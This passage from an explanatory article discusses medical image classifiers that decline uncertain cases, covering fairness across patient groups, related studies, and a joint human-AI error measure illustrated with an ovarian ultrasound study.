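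Suppose there are 100 such patients and the classifier labels 55 correctly. It is confident in 40 of its 45 errors, because it detects no tube, but in only 15 of its 55 correct labels. If it declines to classify the cases it is unsure of, 15 correct and 40 wrong labels remain, and accuracy for the group falls from 55% to 27%.

On the real X-rays, average accuracy improved as the classifier declined more cases, but accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the worst-served group's accuracy fell steadily. Even where every group gained, the groups that were already doing well tended to gain more. Ranking by dropout gave similar results to ranking by top probability. Training the network to be about equally accurate for all groups before any rejection largely solved the problem, but this requires knowing each training patient's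 group.

A classifier can also harm a group by declining its cases more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so abstaining can amplify existing disparities. If the ensemble disagrees more about a group with few training images, rejecting by total uncertainty will send more patients from that group to a doctor, and they may wait longer. Rejecting by aleatoric uncertainty may leave those patients with the classifier, including the ones it gets wrong.

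In later work outside medicine, *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstaining reduced errors overall but changed the balance of outcomes between groups unpredictably. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that, in an income-prediction task, false-negative rates differed by up to 0.4 between groups under uncertainty-based rejection. The gap halved when the classifier also rejected predictions at high risk of unfairness. A hospital can at least check the rejection rate and accuracy for each group before it adopts a threshold.

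### Doctors' errors on the declined cases

Every measure so far that looks only at retained cases ignores what happens to the others. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, point out that such a measure can make it seem best for the classifier to decline everyone. They propose counting all errors, whoever makes them:

joint risk = classifier's errors on retained cases / all cases + doctors' errors on declined cases / all cases.

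The table shows a made-up example with 100 patients, in which doctors also err more often on the cases that the classifier finds uncertain.

| Cases declined | Accuracy on retained cases | Classifier's errors | Doctors' errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0% | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 15 | 92.9% | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 40 | 96.7% | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | undefined | 0 | 13 | 13 |

Accuracy on the retained cases keeps rising as the classifier declines more patients, but the hospital makes the fewest errors when the classifier declines 40. Beyond that point, doctors take over cases that the classifier handles better.

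Konuk and colleagues tested this on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries. About 14 doctors had assessed each examination, and tissue analysis had confirmed the diagnoses. The joint system outperformed both the doctors and the classifier alone when the threshold was well chosen. The best coverage depended heavily on the method. It was 95% for a single network with rescaled probabilities and 60% for one type of ensemble. On images from ultrasound devices absent from training, the joint system's F1 score was about 4% higher than that of the doctors or the classifier alone, and it used 75% less of the doctors' time.

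The best balance generally required more work from doctors for unfamiliar hospitals and devices than for familiar ones. Konuk and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in each new setting to reset the threshold. *Before the Clinic* (2025) also recommends that developers choose the operating point together with clinicians.

The ovarian study computed aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty, but for each method it reported only the score with the lowest joint risk, so it doesn't show which ranking a hospital should use.
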